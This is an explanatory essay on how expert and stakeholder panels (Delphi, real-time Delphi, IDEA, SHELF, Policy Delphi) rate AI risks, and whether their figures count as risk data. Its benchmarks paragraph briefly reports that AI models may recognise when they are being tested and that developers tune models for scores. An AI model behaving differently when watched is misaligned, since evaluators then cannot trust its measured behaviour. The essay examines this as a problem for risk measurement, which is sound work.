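# Expert and stakeholder panels on AI risk and governance, and whether their ratings can serve as risk data

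## What a panel is asked, and what would count as risk data

Researchers, companies and governments ask panels of experts and stakeholders to judge how likely an AI harm is, how bad it would be, and what should be done about it. Such panels are common in AI governance because most of these harms have happened rarely or never, so nobody can estimate their likelihood or severity from records of past accidents. Organisers combine the panellists' scores or probabilities and publish figures that can end up in a ranking of risks, a company's safety policy or a regulator's threshold. Whether those figures should be treated as measurements depends a good deal on what the organisers asked.

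In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi (an anonymous survey in several rounds) with 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked, roughly, how likely it is that within five years people using AI to build weapons or mount cyberattacks will cause more than 100 billion US dollars of loss or more than a million deaths. The average answer was 21%, assuming that governments and companies add no new AI safeguards. That figure is alarming but hard to interpret, because it doesn't come from counting events. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief and don't claim that they match real-world frequencies.

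### The basic terms

Likelihood is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. Risk combines the two. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk as the probability of an event together with the magnitude of its consequences.

*Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper from a working group of the Society for Risk Analysis, lists several ways to write that combination. One is a set of triplets (s, p, c), where s is a scenario, p its probability and c its consequence. Multiplying p by c for each scenario and adding the results gives the expected loss. This is convenient but loses information. A 1% chance of losing 100 billion dollars has the same expected loss as the certainty of losing 1 billion, yet few governments would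 treat the two alike. Another version adds a term K for the background knowledge behind the numbers. Two analysts can both give a probability of 10% when one has decades of failure records and the other has a hunch, and K records that difference.

Panels answer in two main forms. A probability estimate is a stated chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date. A rating is a position on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 for severity, where the numbers give only the order of the levels. On the scale Saeri and colleagues used, a financial loss under 10,000 dollars is level 1 ("negligible"), 1 million to 100 million dollars is level 3 ("substantial"), and 100 billion dollars or more is level 5 ("catastrophic"). Panellists divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, so the points they gave level 5 were their estimated probability of catastrophe.

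Averaging the levels as if they were ordinary numbers can hide large disagreements. Suppose one panellist puts all 100 points on level 3, and another puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the first expects a loss of at most 100 million dollars, while the second sees an even chance of a loss at least a thousand times larger.

A domain expert, such as a virologist or a bank's fraud investigator, has specialist knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur. Saeri and colleagues instead use the term for specialists in AI risk, while Burgman, Layman and French (2021), in *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, define an expert as anyone who has an interest in the problem, understands the question and knows something that could help answer it. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, deploys, regulates or uses an AI system,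 or who lives with its effects. Many people are both experts and stakeholders.

Structured elicitation means collecting judgements by a fixed procedure that controls what people see, when they answer and how the organisers combine the answers. This procedure distinguishes a panel from an informal consultation with reputable people.

### Facts, severity and values

AI governance panels tend to mix three kinds of question, often in one questionnaire and sometimes in one item.

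Some questions are about what will happen, such as whether AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks will cause more than 100 billion dollars of loss by September 2030. On that date the answer will be yes or no, though people may dispute how the losses were counted. The outcome could prove an estimate of 0% or 100% wrong, but it can't refute an estimate of 21%, which is compatible with either result. Anyone can still use the outcome to score that estimate, alone or along with many others.

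Other questions ask how severe one harm is compared with another, which is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of values. The top level of Saeri and colleagues' scale covers ten areas of harm, and it puts more than a million deaths beside "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The researchers themselves wonder whether lock-in belongs closer to 100 million deaths. Suppose lock-in happened and historians recorded everything about it, including how many people lived under it, for how long, and how many died. The record would show who had misjudged those facts, but not how to weigh lost political freedom against lost lives, so two people with the complete record could still disagree.

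Other questions concern who should act, or which rule is desirable. The same panel rated how responsible various actors are for each risk, including whether the companies that supply computing power and data should answer for harms that arise when many AI systems interact. Suppose investigators trace such a harm to a particular data centre. Someone who thinks suppliers should be responsible will see this as confirmation, but someone who holds the developer responsible for making the design choices will have no reason to change their mind. Saeri and colleagues similarly call disagreement about responsibility largely normative, and disagreement about who is vulnerable largely empirical, meaning that better evidence could in principle resolve it.

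The division is harder to maintain in a questionnaire. That study defines responsibility as a mixture of obligation (who ought to take the lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (whose conduct contributes to the harm). Only obligation is purely a question of values; the other two have factual answers. A panellist who thinks that a regulator ought to act but lacks the staff to do so has to combine both views in one rating out of five, and a reader cannot recover them from that rating.

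In other fields, organisers often avoid the problem by leaving value questions out. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) report in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that structured protocols cover only facts, expressed as numbers and probabilities, because decision-makers often treat the results the same way as measurements. Organisers of AI panels have reasons to ask for more, since governments want to know what informed people think they should do. But an opinion about what a government should do is not a measurement, even when it is reported alongside a probability.

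### Where numbers about AI risk come from

Observation can settle factual questions, but panels are asked them too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, groups the available numbers by source: experiments and benchmarks, records of past incidents, and expert judgement.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models, are good at showing that a capability exists but poor at showing how often anyone will use it to do damage, or how much damage would follow. For example, an AI model may solve most of the exercises in a hacking benchmark, but a real attack also requires an attacker with a motive, a target with weak defences, and further steps that the benchmark leaves out. Workshop participants also complained that models reach the top of the scale, after which the test no longer distinguishes between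 them, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. They added that developers can tune for a good score and that they report results in formats that nobody can compare.

Incident records, by contrast, document real harm, but they lack coverage and detail. Developers publicise successes more readily than failures. Entries often establish that something happened without identifying which AI tool was involved or what it contributed, and the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's part even where other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage vary widely across sources. To measure how much AI adds to cybercrime, an analyst also needs to know what cybercrime looks like without AI, and that baseline is disappearing as attackers quietly adopt AI. The records contain no cases of the catastrophic harms.

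So organisers ask panels to fill two gaps, one between a capability in the laboratory and a harm in the world, and the other between past harms and larger or newer ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes in detail how to fill the first gap. Its method breaks an attack into steps and quantities, and asks experts what value each quantity would take if an AI model could manage benchmark tasks at each of five levels of difficulty. The experts are estimating a relationship between benchmark performance and real-world harm that no experiment has measured.

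Jackson and colleagues accept this use of panels but call it compensation for weak evaluation methods, and warn that relying on it too heavily moves the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. Expert judgement is also slow and expensive to collect, and prone to biases such as overconfidence. Most awkwardly, it depends on the other two sources, because experts with no prior data to calibrate on struggle to give informed answers. A panel is therefore likely to be weakest where organisers need it most. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has long worked on elicitation for public policy, says in his talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that it is no cheap substitute for doing the science. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper behind the talk, adds that on some topics nobody knows enough to make informed predictions, however distinguished the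 panel.

### Four requirements for risk data

A panel's answer is risk data when it is a number about the likelihood or size of harm that is fit to enter a risk model or a decision rule. A workable test has four requirements: a defined event, a stated uncertainty, a traceable method, and some check against real-world evidence. The 21% from the opening question meets some of these better than others.

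An event is defined if two strangers could later agree on whether it had happened. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* sets out the European Food Safety Authority's approach, in which a question for experts should specify the place, time and units, and concern something observable in principle. The question behind the 21% estimate is clear about time but less clear about the rest. "Catastrophic" covers ten areas of harm, so one panellist may have had a pandemic in mind and another a banking collapse. A loss of 50 billion dollars fits no category, because "severe" stops at 10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at 100 billion. (The researchers raised the upper threshold after a pilot because some risks already cost more than 10 billion a year.) The estimate also assumes that nobody adds AI safeguards. If governments or companies add some before 2030, that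 condition will not have been met, and nobody will be able to score the estimate. Some of these problems come from fitting 24 very different risks onto one scale, which may be acceptable for a rough ordering of priorities.

An uncertainty range needs an explanation of what it covers. The published range around the 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It is a bootstrap interval, calculated by resampling the panel's own answers, and it indicates how far the average might have moved with a different draw of similar experts. It does not cover the possibility that such experts are all biased in the same direction. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each interval instead shows how unsure an individual expert is about one quantity, assuming the risk model's structure is correct.

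A method is traceable if an outsider can work back from the published figure to the wording of the question, the people who answered, their separate answers and the rule used to combine them. Hemming and colleagues hold elicited judgements to the standards that scientists apply to measurements, including transparency and repeatability. The 21% figure does well on traceability because Saeri and colleagues published their data, the full severity scale and a selection of the panellists' written reasons.

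Checking the ratings against real outcomes is the hard part. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Waiting until 2030 would not help much. If the five years pass without the catastrophe, a panel that said 5% will have given that outcome a 95% chance, and a panel that said 21% will have given it 79%, so the evidence will favour the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.

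Organisers can test the panellists on something else. Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to estimate 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and the density of a destructive starfish, and scored the estimates when the monitoring data came in. A check like that is far better than none, but it is indirect, and it applies to AI catastrophes only to the extent that people who are good at one task are also good at the other.

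Answers to pure value questions cannot pass this test, however careful the procedure, because there is no event to define and nothing to check. They can still be good evidence of what a group wants. Aven and colleagues argue that a trustworthy risk analysis visibly separates data, justified beliefs and value judgements, and that science alone cannot determine how safe is safe enough.

### Reliability and validity

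A panel can be reliable without being valid, or valid without being reliable. In measurement, a method is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures.

Saeri and colleagues report a clear failure of validity in their own study. One of the 24 risks was AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could themselves suffer harm. The severity scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so the instructions told panellists to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of how much the risk matters. Repeating the survey might well produce the same low scores, but they would still not measure the severity of the risk. The researchers left the AI welfare scores out of their charts.

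Aven and Heide (2009) observe in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* that, in risk analysis generally, what makes a probability valid depends on what one takes a probability to be. If it is a frequency, the share of cases in which the event would occur over endless repetitions, then it has a true value, and a valid estimate is close to that value. Nobody can rerun 2025 to 2030, so the panel's 21% is a degree of belief. On average, the panel is about as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 21 of the 100 balls are red. The 21% may be valid as a record of belief, but someone setting a safety threshold also wants some reason to think that events which such panels put at 21% happen about a fifth of the time.

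Reliability is easier to test, and estimates can differ widely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates from human experts and from AI models simulating experts of how much AI would add to the risk from one kind of ransomware attack. The humans' estimates were higher, in places by more than a factor of ten.

Common data and training do not guarantee agreement either. Burgman and colleagues describe an exercise in which thirteen European research groups received the same information about Chernobyl fallout and separately estimated how much radioactive caesium had built up in people's bodies. One of the two groups whose results they show came very close for 1989. The other's estimate for that year was too low because it wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil. It still matched the highest readings, because it had also overestimated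 how much people differed from one another and the two errors cancelled out.

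## Who sits on the panel and whom they represent

Organisers influence a panel's result when they choose its members, because people can answer the same question with very different numbers. In two 2024 surveys reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025), 56% of U.S. AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of U.S. adults. On a panel with equal numbers from each group, about 37% would expect a positive effect, and an organiser could get any figure from 17% to 56% by changing the mix.

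### What each group can know

No single profession knows enough to estimate, for example, how many users of companion chatbots (AI systems that people talk to for friendship or emotional support) will suffer serious harm to their mental health next year.

The domain expert here is a psychiatrist, who knows how often people with depression get worse without any chatbot and how hard it is to establish what caused a crisis. An engineer with model-building knowledge (a working understanding of how developers train, test and deploy AI models) knows how safety filters fail and how much an update can change a chatbot's personality. The psychiatrist may not know that updates can do this, and the engineer may not know which patients it would hurt.

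Users know how people actually use a product, which can differ from what its makers intended. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studied heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika through a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews. According to a summary from the Sentience Institute, people used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, despite how the companies brand them. Participants also formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities. An engineer who counted only users of companion apps would miss part of the risk. A panel of heavy users would also leave out people who gave up on the product after a bad week.

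AI can affect people who don't use it. A parent or spouse may notice that someone is withdrawing before that person does, but will usually know of only one or two cases. A regulator knows which rules the agency has the staff to enforce and may see complaints from hundreds of families, but only from those who knew where to complain.

Generalist forecasters may have no expertise in chatbots or psychiatry, but they are skilled at finding comparable past cases and turning them into probabilities. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought some of these forecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimates, but were less sure about new and highly technical questions, such as how much a given AI capability helps an attacker at one step of a cyberattack.

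### People who know both fields

Most questions about AI risk involve both AI and another field. Jackson and colleagues consider human domain experts the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. The 22 experts at the workshop added that meaningful estimates require people who combine deep domain knowledge with enough understanding of AI development, and that such people are rarer still. This is their opinion rather than a count, but it is plausible. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more people learn how AI systems behave in practice and how they change particular fields.

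Until then, organisers can mix experts from different fields, brief the panel, or pair its members. Mixing is the simplest, but an average of two half-informed answers is not the same as one informed answer. Suppose an AI engineer and a bank's fraud investigator separately estimate what share of scam calls with a cloned voice will end in a payment. Each has to guess at the part outside their field, and the average includes both guesses.

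Pairing avoids this by splitting the question. The engineer estimates how often the cloned voice will fool the person who answers, say 30% of calls. The investigator estimates how often a customer who believes the voice goes on to pay, say 10%. Multiplying the two gives the share of calls that end in payment, 3%. The pair must agree on what each estimate covers. If the investigator's 10% was a share of all scam calls, not just those in which the customer believed the voice, then 10% was already the answer and 3% is far too low.

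A briefing gives panellists the knowledge they lack before they make their estimates. Domain experts might watch a demonstration of the AI model and read its test results, while engineers read an account of how the harm usually unfolds. But whoever writes the briefing influences every panellist at once. If it exaggerates what the model can do, all the estimates may rise together, and the panel's close agreement will make them look reliable.

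### Two meanings of "representative"

Organisers often call a panel representative, and they can mean two quite different things.

In statistics, a sample represents a defined population if each member of that population had a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center surveyed the public using a standing panel of randomly selected adults, recruited so that nearly all US adults had some chance of selection. Pew weights the answers to match the population by gender, race, education and other traits. The 17% is therefore an estimate for US adults in general, with a margin of error.

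Nobody can draw a random sample of all AI experts, because there is no complete list of them. People don't need a licence to work on AI, so there is no register like the one for doctors. It is also unclear who should count as an expert. A lawyer who specialises in AI liability and a chip designer know different things, and a reasonable list might include both, either or neither. Pew Research Center made its own list from the authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences in 2023 and 2024, which covered business, social impacts and ethics as well as technical subjects. This approach is sensible, but it leaves out engineers who never publish or speak at conferences, and Pew surveyed only people living in the United States. The survey had 1,013 respondents, and Pew warns that the results represent only their views.

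In the other sense, a panel is representative if it contains a good spread of perspectives. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, took this approach in a series of workshops on the effects of AI products. They did not try to match the proportions in any population, but they put company employees, researchers and students in every group and included at least two people with a computer science background, so that no group would be one-sided.

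A spread of panellists is the better choice for finding risks. If one panellist out of 50 knows about a failure the other 49 have never heard of, that person adds it to the list of risks. When answers are averaged, the same person moves the result by only a fiftieth of the difference between their answer and the average of the others.

When organisers recruit a panel for variety, its results describe only the panel, because its members are not a sample drawn from a defined population. The organisers can report that 40 per cent of the panel expects an outcome, but not that 40 per cent of experts do. Panellists are not delegates either. A nurse on the panel can describe what nurses see, but other nurses did not choose that person to speak for them.

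### How recruitment tilts a panel

Without a list, organisers rely on volunteers, on personal contacts, and on whoever answers the email. Each of these can tilt the result.

Self-nomination favours people who already care about the subject. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who develop AI in companies. They mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting, which they acknowledge may have attracted people interested in it. They found that companies seldom involve the people their systems affect. Less interested developers would presumably have reported even less involvement, so the bias makes the finding more convincing. The direction of the bias is harder to determine for a risk panel. A call for "AI risk experts" attracts people who think the risk is large enough to devote a career to, while a call for "AI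 developers" attracts people who think the technology is worth building, and neither group is obviously closer to the truth.

In snowball recruitment, organisers ask each recruit to suggest others, and people mostly suggest people they know. In a hypothetical field with two camps of equal size, everyone names two new people and 80% of the nominations stay within the camp. If organisers start with ten people from one camp, they will get 20 more in the first round and 40 in the second. About 53 of the 70 panellists, or 76%, will belong to the camp they started with.

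The same people also appear repeatedly in small fields. Krystal Jackson, the workshop paper's lead author, is a named panellist in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi. One shared name proves very little, but if several panels draw on the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Non-response is the hardest source of bias to detect. An organiser can compare the employers and countries of those who accepted the invitation with those of people who ignored it, but cannot compare their views. People who think the exercise is pointless will probably not reply, and the panel will then look more united than the field is.

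### Re-weighting a lopsided panel

If organisers know that a panel is lopsided, they can give some answers more weight than others. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of a certain AI accident within five years. Seventy of them build AI models, and their mean estimate is 10%. The other 30 work in medicine, law or civil society, and their mean estimate is 30%. The plain average is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%.

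Now suppose the organisers decide that builders should count for only 40% of the result. Each builder's answer gets a weight of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and every other answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.3, or 2. The weighted average is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

The estimate has risen by 6 percentage points although nobody has changed their mind. The rise equals the cut in the builders' share (0.3) multiplied by the gap between the two groups' means (20 points). If the groups had agreed, the choice of weights would have made no difference. The weighted figure is also less stable because it depends more heavily on 30 people. By a standard approximation (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the 100 weighted answers carry about as much information as 70 unweighted ones.

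Pollsters can take their targets from a census, but there is no census of AI experts, which is why Pew Research Center left its experts' answers unweighted. The organisers in the example might have chosen 40% because they believe that builders make up that share of the field, a factual claim that better data could show to be wrong. Or they might have felt that builders shouldn't have a majority on a question about their own products. That is a judgement about whose opinion should count, and it changes a number that looks purely factual.

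Weighting also can't recover answers that nobody gave. Suppose the builders who worry most about accidents didn't reply, perhaps because their employers dislike such surveys, and the true mean for all builders is 20%. The weighted average should then be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% = 26%, but you couldn't tell this from the data. If the panel includes no patients, weighting can't add their views. And if both groups make the same mistake, such as overestimating how fast hospitals adopt new software, no weighting will remove it.

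### Companion chatbots: 45 people and 244 risks

The workshops by Govers and colleagues are a good example of what a varied but unrepresentative panel can contribute. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) uses their results. According to the paper, 45 AI practitioners, all of whom used companion chatbots, named 244 distinct risks over eight sessions. The participants started without a list of known risks.

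Govers and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists and posters in Cambridge, Oxford and London, and paid them £20 each. Participants worked in groups of four to seven for 105 minutes, playing the developers of an imaginary AI companion called Salieri. The researchers asked them to name risks that a development team could realistically address. For example, "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough, unlike "mental health".

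Their backgrounds influenced their suggestions. A participant who worked in policy proposed approving chatbots the way the US drug regulator approves medicines. A selection of the risks that Zhou and colleagues later compiled includes standard ones, such as data breaches and biased training data. Others seem to come from people who know the products well, such as the risk that users will feel harmed if the chatbot changes, or that the chatbot will exclude people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

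The two papers differ slightly in their accounts of the workshops. Govers and colleagues' table of participants lists nine companion workshops, not eight, with 45 people in total, excluding two early trial sessions. Six of the nine groups had an AI assistant that could suggest risks. Some of the 244 risks may therefore have come from the assistant, although Govers and colleagues report that AI directly generated fewer than a quarter of the ideas in their study.

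The panel also represents only a narrow range of chatbot users. All participants had degrees, and about 70% had a master's or doctorate. The youngest person in any of Govers and colleagues' workshops was 22. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, cites a survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they use chatbots. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the workshops imitate companies' early internal meetings, not an ideal form of public participation. For a later experiment, they recruited 40 young and mostly non-Western chatbot users, 13 of whom said that technology had already harmed them, but they note that they still had no mental health clinicians or social workers.

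In four further workshops on a less familiar domain, Govers and colleagues asked groups made up mostly of people from computing to consider an AI system that monitors and allocates donor kidneys. These groups ran out of ideas more easily and named significantly fewer effects. Their limited domain knowledge may explain this, though kidney allocation may also just have fewer effects to name.

The participants named the risks but did not score them. The researchers hired five outside annotators through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey respondents, to rate each risk for likelihood, severity and other qualities. Their agreement was good, at 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But this measures only how consistent the raters were, and nobody compared the likelihood ratings with what happened to users. The list is therefore good evidence that people who know the products can conceive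 of these harms, but almost no evidence of how common the harms are.

### The case for including affected people

Kallina and colleagues also examined 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups, and found five main reasons for involving stakeholders. Twenty-six organisations wanted to shift decision-making power towards the people AI affects, and 26 wanted developers to understand the setting in which a system will operate. Twenty-two hoped to anticipate risks better, 16 cited public understanding and trust, and 15 cited outside scrutiny.

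In the survey of 130 developers, 58% said they wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, but only 11% wanted to give a say to the people their system affects. While 28% thought their system affected the general public, only 4% involved the public in its development. Similarly, 32% thought it affected people who don't use it, but only 11% involved them. Developers who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. They usually consulted outsiders to test a prototype or an interface, after managers had already decided what the system was for. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

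The EU AI Act does little to ensure that the people who use an AI system or are affected by it are involved. Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, searched the Act for duties to involve them and found no mention of participation in Article 9, on risk management, or Article 27, on assessing effects on fundamental rights. Only Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, explicitly suggests it.

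A rating panel wouldn't satisfy much of the guidance anyway. Ullstein and colleagues discuss Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which ranks ways of involving citizens by how much power the citizens gain. Arnstein classed consultation as "tokenism". Asking affected people to rate a harm from 1 to 5, and then leaving the decision to someone else, is consultation. Their ratings may help anticipate risks, but the process doesn't shift any power to them.

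A more basic objection is that including people affected by a harm does not make a panel's probability estimates accurate. Suppose 40 engineers and psychiatrists put the chance of some harm at 5% on average. Twenty people who have suffered that harm then join the panel and give an average estimate of 26%, which raises the overall average to 12%. The new members may know about cases that professionals never see, or they may overestimate how common their own experience is. Neither the higher average nor the fairness of inviting them shows which is true.

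This objection is correct, but it applies to everyone on the panel. An engineer's job title doesn't make their probability estimates accurate either, and only a track record can show whether people with higher status are more accurate. The objection also applies only to probabilities. Someone only has to notice a harm to put it on the list, and affected people are well placed to do that. They also have evidence about severity that others lack. For example, a person who has lost an AI companion after an update knows something firsthand about how bad that loss is.

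It therefore makes sense to ask affected people to help write the list of harms and the severity scale, whether or not they also estimate probabilities. Everyone who does estimate probabilities can answer the same calibration questions, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. Organisers can also publish each group's estimates separately. In the example, the 12% figure matches neither group's average, but seeing 5% and 26% side by side gives readers a reason to ask the second group which cases they had in mind.

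## How a panel is run, in rounds or live

Organisers have to decide when panel members will see each other's answers and whether they will talk to one another. Either decision can change the panel's final figure, even if no one learns anything new about the risk.

Organisers worry about three problems in particular. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number a person thinks of or hears. Herding is copying other people's answers instead of relying on your own knowledge. Dominance occurs when one member sways the group through status or talkativeness rather than knowledge. Several procedures limit these problems, but each has a drawback, usually that it takes more time or allows less conversation.

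### The classic Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. According to *The Delphi Technique*, its first notable use was a project for the US Air Force, in which experts considered bombing strategies from the point of view of Soviet planners.

The organisers send every panellist the same questionnaire. Panellists answer privately and give their reasons. The organisers then send back a summary, typically the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers), along with the reasons but no names. Panellists then answer again, keeping or changing their first figure. After the last round, the organisers report the median of the final answers and how widely those answers vary.

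Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explained how these features counter the faults of committees. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people. Controlled feedback cuts out "noise", meaning talk that serves the interests of the speaker or the group instead of solving the problem. Taking the median of the final answers, instead of asking for agreement, eases the pressure to conform. Organisers often stop when the answers converge, but a Delphi does not have to end in consensus. Steiner (2026) lists aggregation "rather than forced agreement" among the method's key characteristics.

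The main drawback of rounds is that they take time, and people leave. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, says two or three rounds are usually enough and warns that more experts drop out as rounds are added. Dropout can look like growing agreement. Suppose 15 panellists put a risk at 5% and five put it at 30%, for an average of 11%. If three of the five tire of being in the minority and leave, the average falls to 8% and the spread narrows, although nobody has changed their mind.

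### The real-time Delphi

*RT Delphi* (Gordon and Pease, 2006) replaces the rounds with an online questionnaire that stays open until a closing date. The group's figures and comments update as answers arrive, and panellists can revise their own as often as they like. The paper's first example asked a panel to prioritise strategies against terrorism by a lone individual. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, says the rounds of a conventional Delphi can take months. It keeps its real-time surveys open for weeks, and its study of how to govern artificial general intelligence had 335 participants, according to its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.

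Everyone sees the same summary in the second round of a classic Delphi, but in a real-time Delphi the summary depends on when each panellist logs in, as a reader commented below i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*. The first panellist sees no other answers, and the last sees nearly all of them.

When panellists can see the average of the answers so far, the order in which they answer can change the result a good deal. In a panel of ten, five might privately put a risk at 10% and five at 40%. The first to answer enters their own view, and each later panellist enters a figure halfway between their own view and the average so far. The final average is then about 31% if the five with the higher estimate answer first and about 19% if they answer last, although the average of the private views is 25% either way.

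Real panellists may herd less than this, and early ones can come back and revise their estimates, though many won't. As a simple precaution, the organisers can hide the group's answers until a panellist has entered a first estimate, and keep that estimate on file. They can then compare the average of the first estimates with the final average.

Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, compared data from real-time and conventional Delphi studies. They examined the effects of initial conditions, feedback and repeated answering separately, and found no significant differences in the final results. They also report that the real-time form reduces drop-out. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, judged the information from an early real-time study comparable to that from the slower conventional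 method.

These results are reassuring about the reliability of a live display, though failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. They provide no evidence about its validity.

### The IDEA protocol

Panellists in a Delphi usually don't speak to one another. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), panellists each make a private estimate, talk with one another, and then make a second private estimate. Researchers have used it to gather estimates about AI-assisted cyberattacks, among other subjects.

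In the first step, panellists study the evidence and answer alone. For a quantity, such as how many hospitals will report a serious AI-related error next year, the question has four parts:

1. What is the lowest the number could plausibly be?
2. What is the highest it could plausibly be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

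Panelists consider the extremes first because people who start with a best guess anchor on it and then give a range that is too narrow. The extremes give them a different starting point. Anca Hanea, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who helped develop the protocol, explained this in an interview with Vorbach, in *Structured Expert Judgment*.

The fourth part lets organisers compare ranges from cautious and confident people. Suppose a panellist gives a lowest value of 5, a highest of 20 and a best guess of 10, with 60% confidence that the range contains the true value. To turn this into a 90% range, the organisers can multiply each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower distance grows from 5 to 7.5 and the upper from 10 to 15, giving a range of 2.5 to 25. This assumes that the panellist's uncertainty grows in proportion, which may not be true. For the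 probability of a single event, organisers usually leave the fourth part out, because nobody can observe a "true" probability to compare with the range.

A facilitator then shows the group an anonymous plot of everyone's answers, and the panellists discuss why some are high and others low. Hanea sees anchoring on the private first estimate as useful, because people who have worked hard on a number want a solid argument before they abandon it. After the discussion they answer again in private, so someone who agreed with their boss aloud can keep their original estimate without anyone knowing. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, so the group doesn't have to agree.

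Hanea says that whenever her team has checked, experts' answers were better calibrated and more informative after the discussion. She concedes that nobody can prove that the individual precautions against bias work.

### SHELF

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, for workshops with a trained facilitator. The group ends by agreeing on one probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value is.

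A panel might be asked how many days a hospital would need to recover from an AI-assisted ransomware attack. After reading a shared evidence file, each expert privately writes down plausible limits, a median and two quartiles. One expert might give limits of 2 and 60 days, a median of 10 and quartiles of 6 and 18. This expert thinks recovery is equally likely to take more or less than 10 days, with a 25% chance of taking more than 18. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's figures, shows all the curves and starts a discussion.

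The facilitator then asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing the private judgements and hearing the arguments. This makes agreement easier, because the experts can describe the observer's view without giving up their own. Once the group agrees on its figures, the facilitator fits a curve to them and states what it implies, such as a 5% chance of more than 40 days. If the experts think that is wrong, they adjust the curve.

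A risk model can use the agreed curve directly, and the experts have examined and approved it as a whole, whereas an IDEA panel may produce an average that none of its members believes. But negotiating one curve as a group gives a dominant person another chance to influence it, so the method relies heavily on the facilitator. The agreed curve can also hide disagreement. If half the experts expected about five days and half about 50, readers will only learn this if the organisers also publish the private curves.

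### The Policy Delphi

These procedures suit questions that have a correct answer. Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions about what someone should do. Unlike organisers of a conventional Delphi, its organisers look for the strongest opposing views on a policy and the reasons behind them, according to *The Delphi Technique*.

The panel first defines the issue and lists the options, including ones that few members like. Panellists then rate each option, usually on separate scales for desirability and feasibility. In later rounds, the organisers report the points of disagreement to the panellists and ask them to explain their positions and assess one another's arguments. This may not reduce the disagreement, but a decision-maker will know what it is about.

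Suppose 20 people rate a proposal to license developers of advanced AI models from 1 (very desirable) to 4 (very undesirable), and ten choose 1 while ten choose 4. The average is 2.5, a view that nobody holds. The opponents' reasons might show that six of them would support licensing if they thought the regulator could hire enough engineers, while four object to it in principle. More government funding for the regulator might persuade the six, but it wouldn't persuade the other four.

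Separate scales also avoid mixing duty with capability, as Saeri and colleagues' responsibility ratings did. The Policy Delphi does not produce risk data and isn't meant to. If organisers run a normal Delphi on a value question and report that the answers converged, they may have measured only people's willingness to give in.

### Does it help to see or discuss other people's answers?

Experiments on this seem to contradict one another, partly because people can become more accurate without the group's average improving. A piece of algebra called the diversity prediction theorem shows why:

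squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

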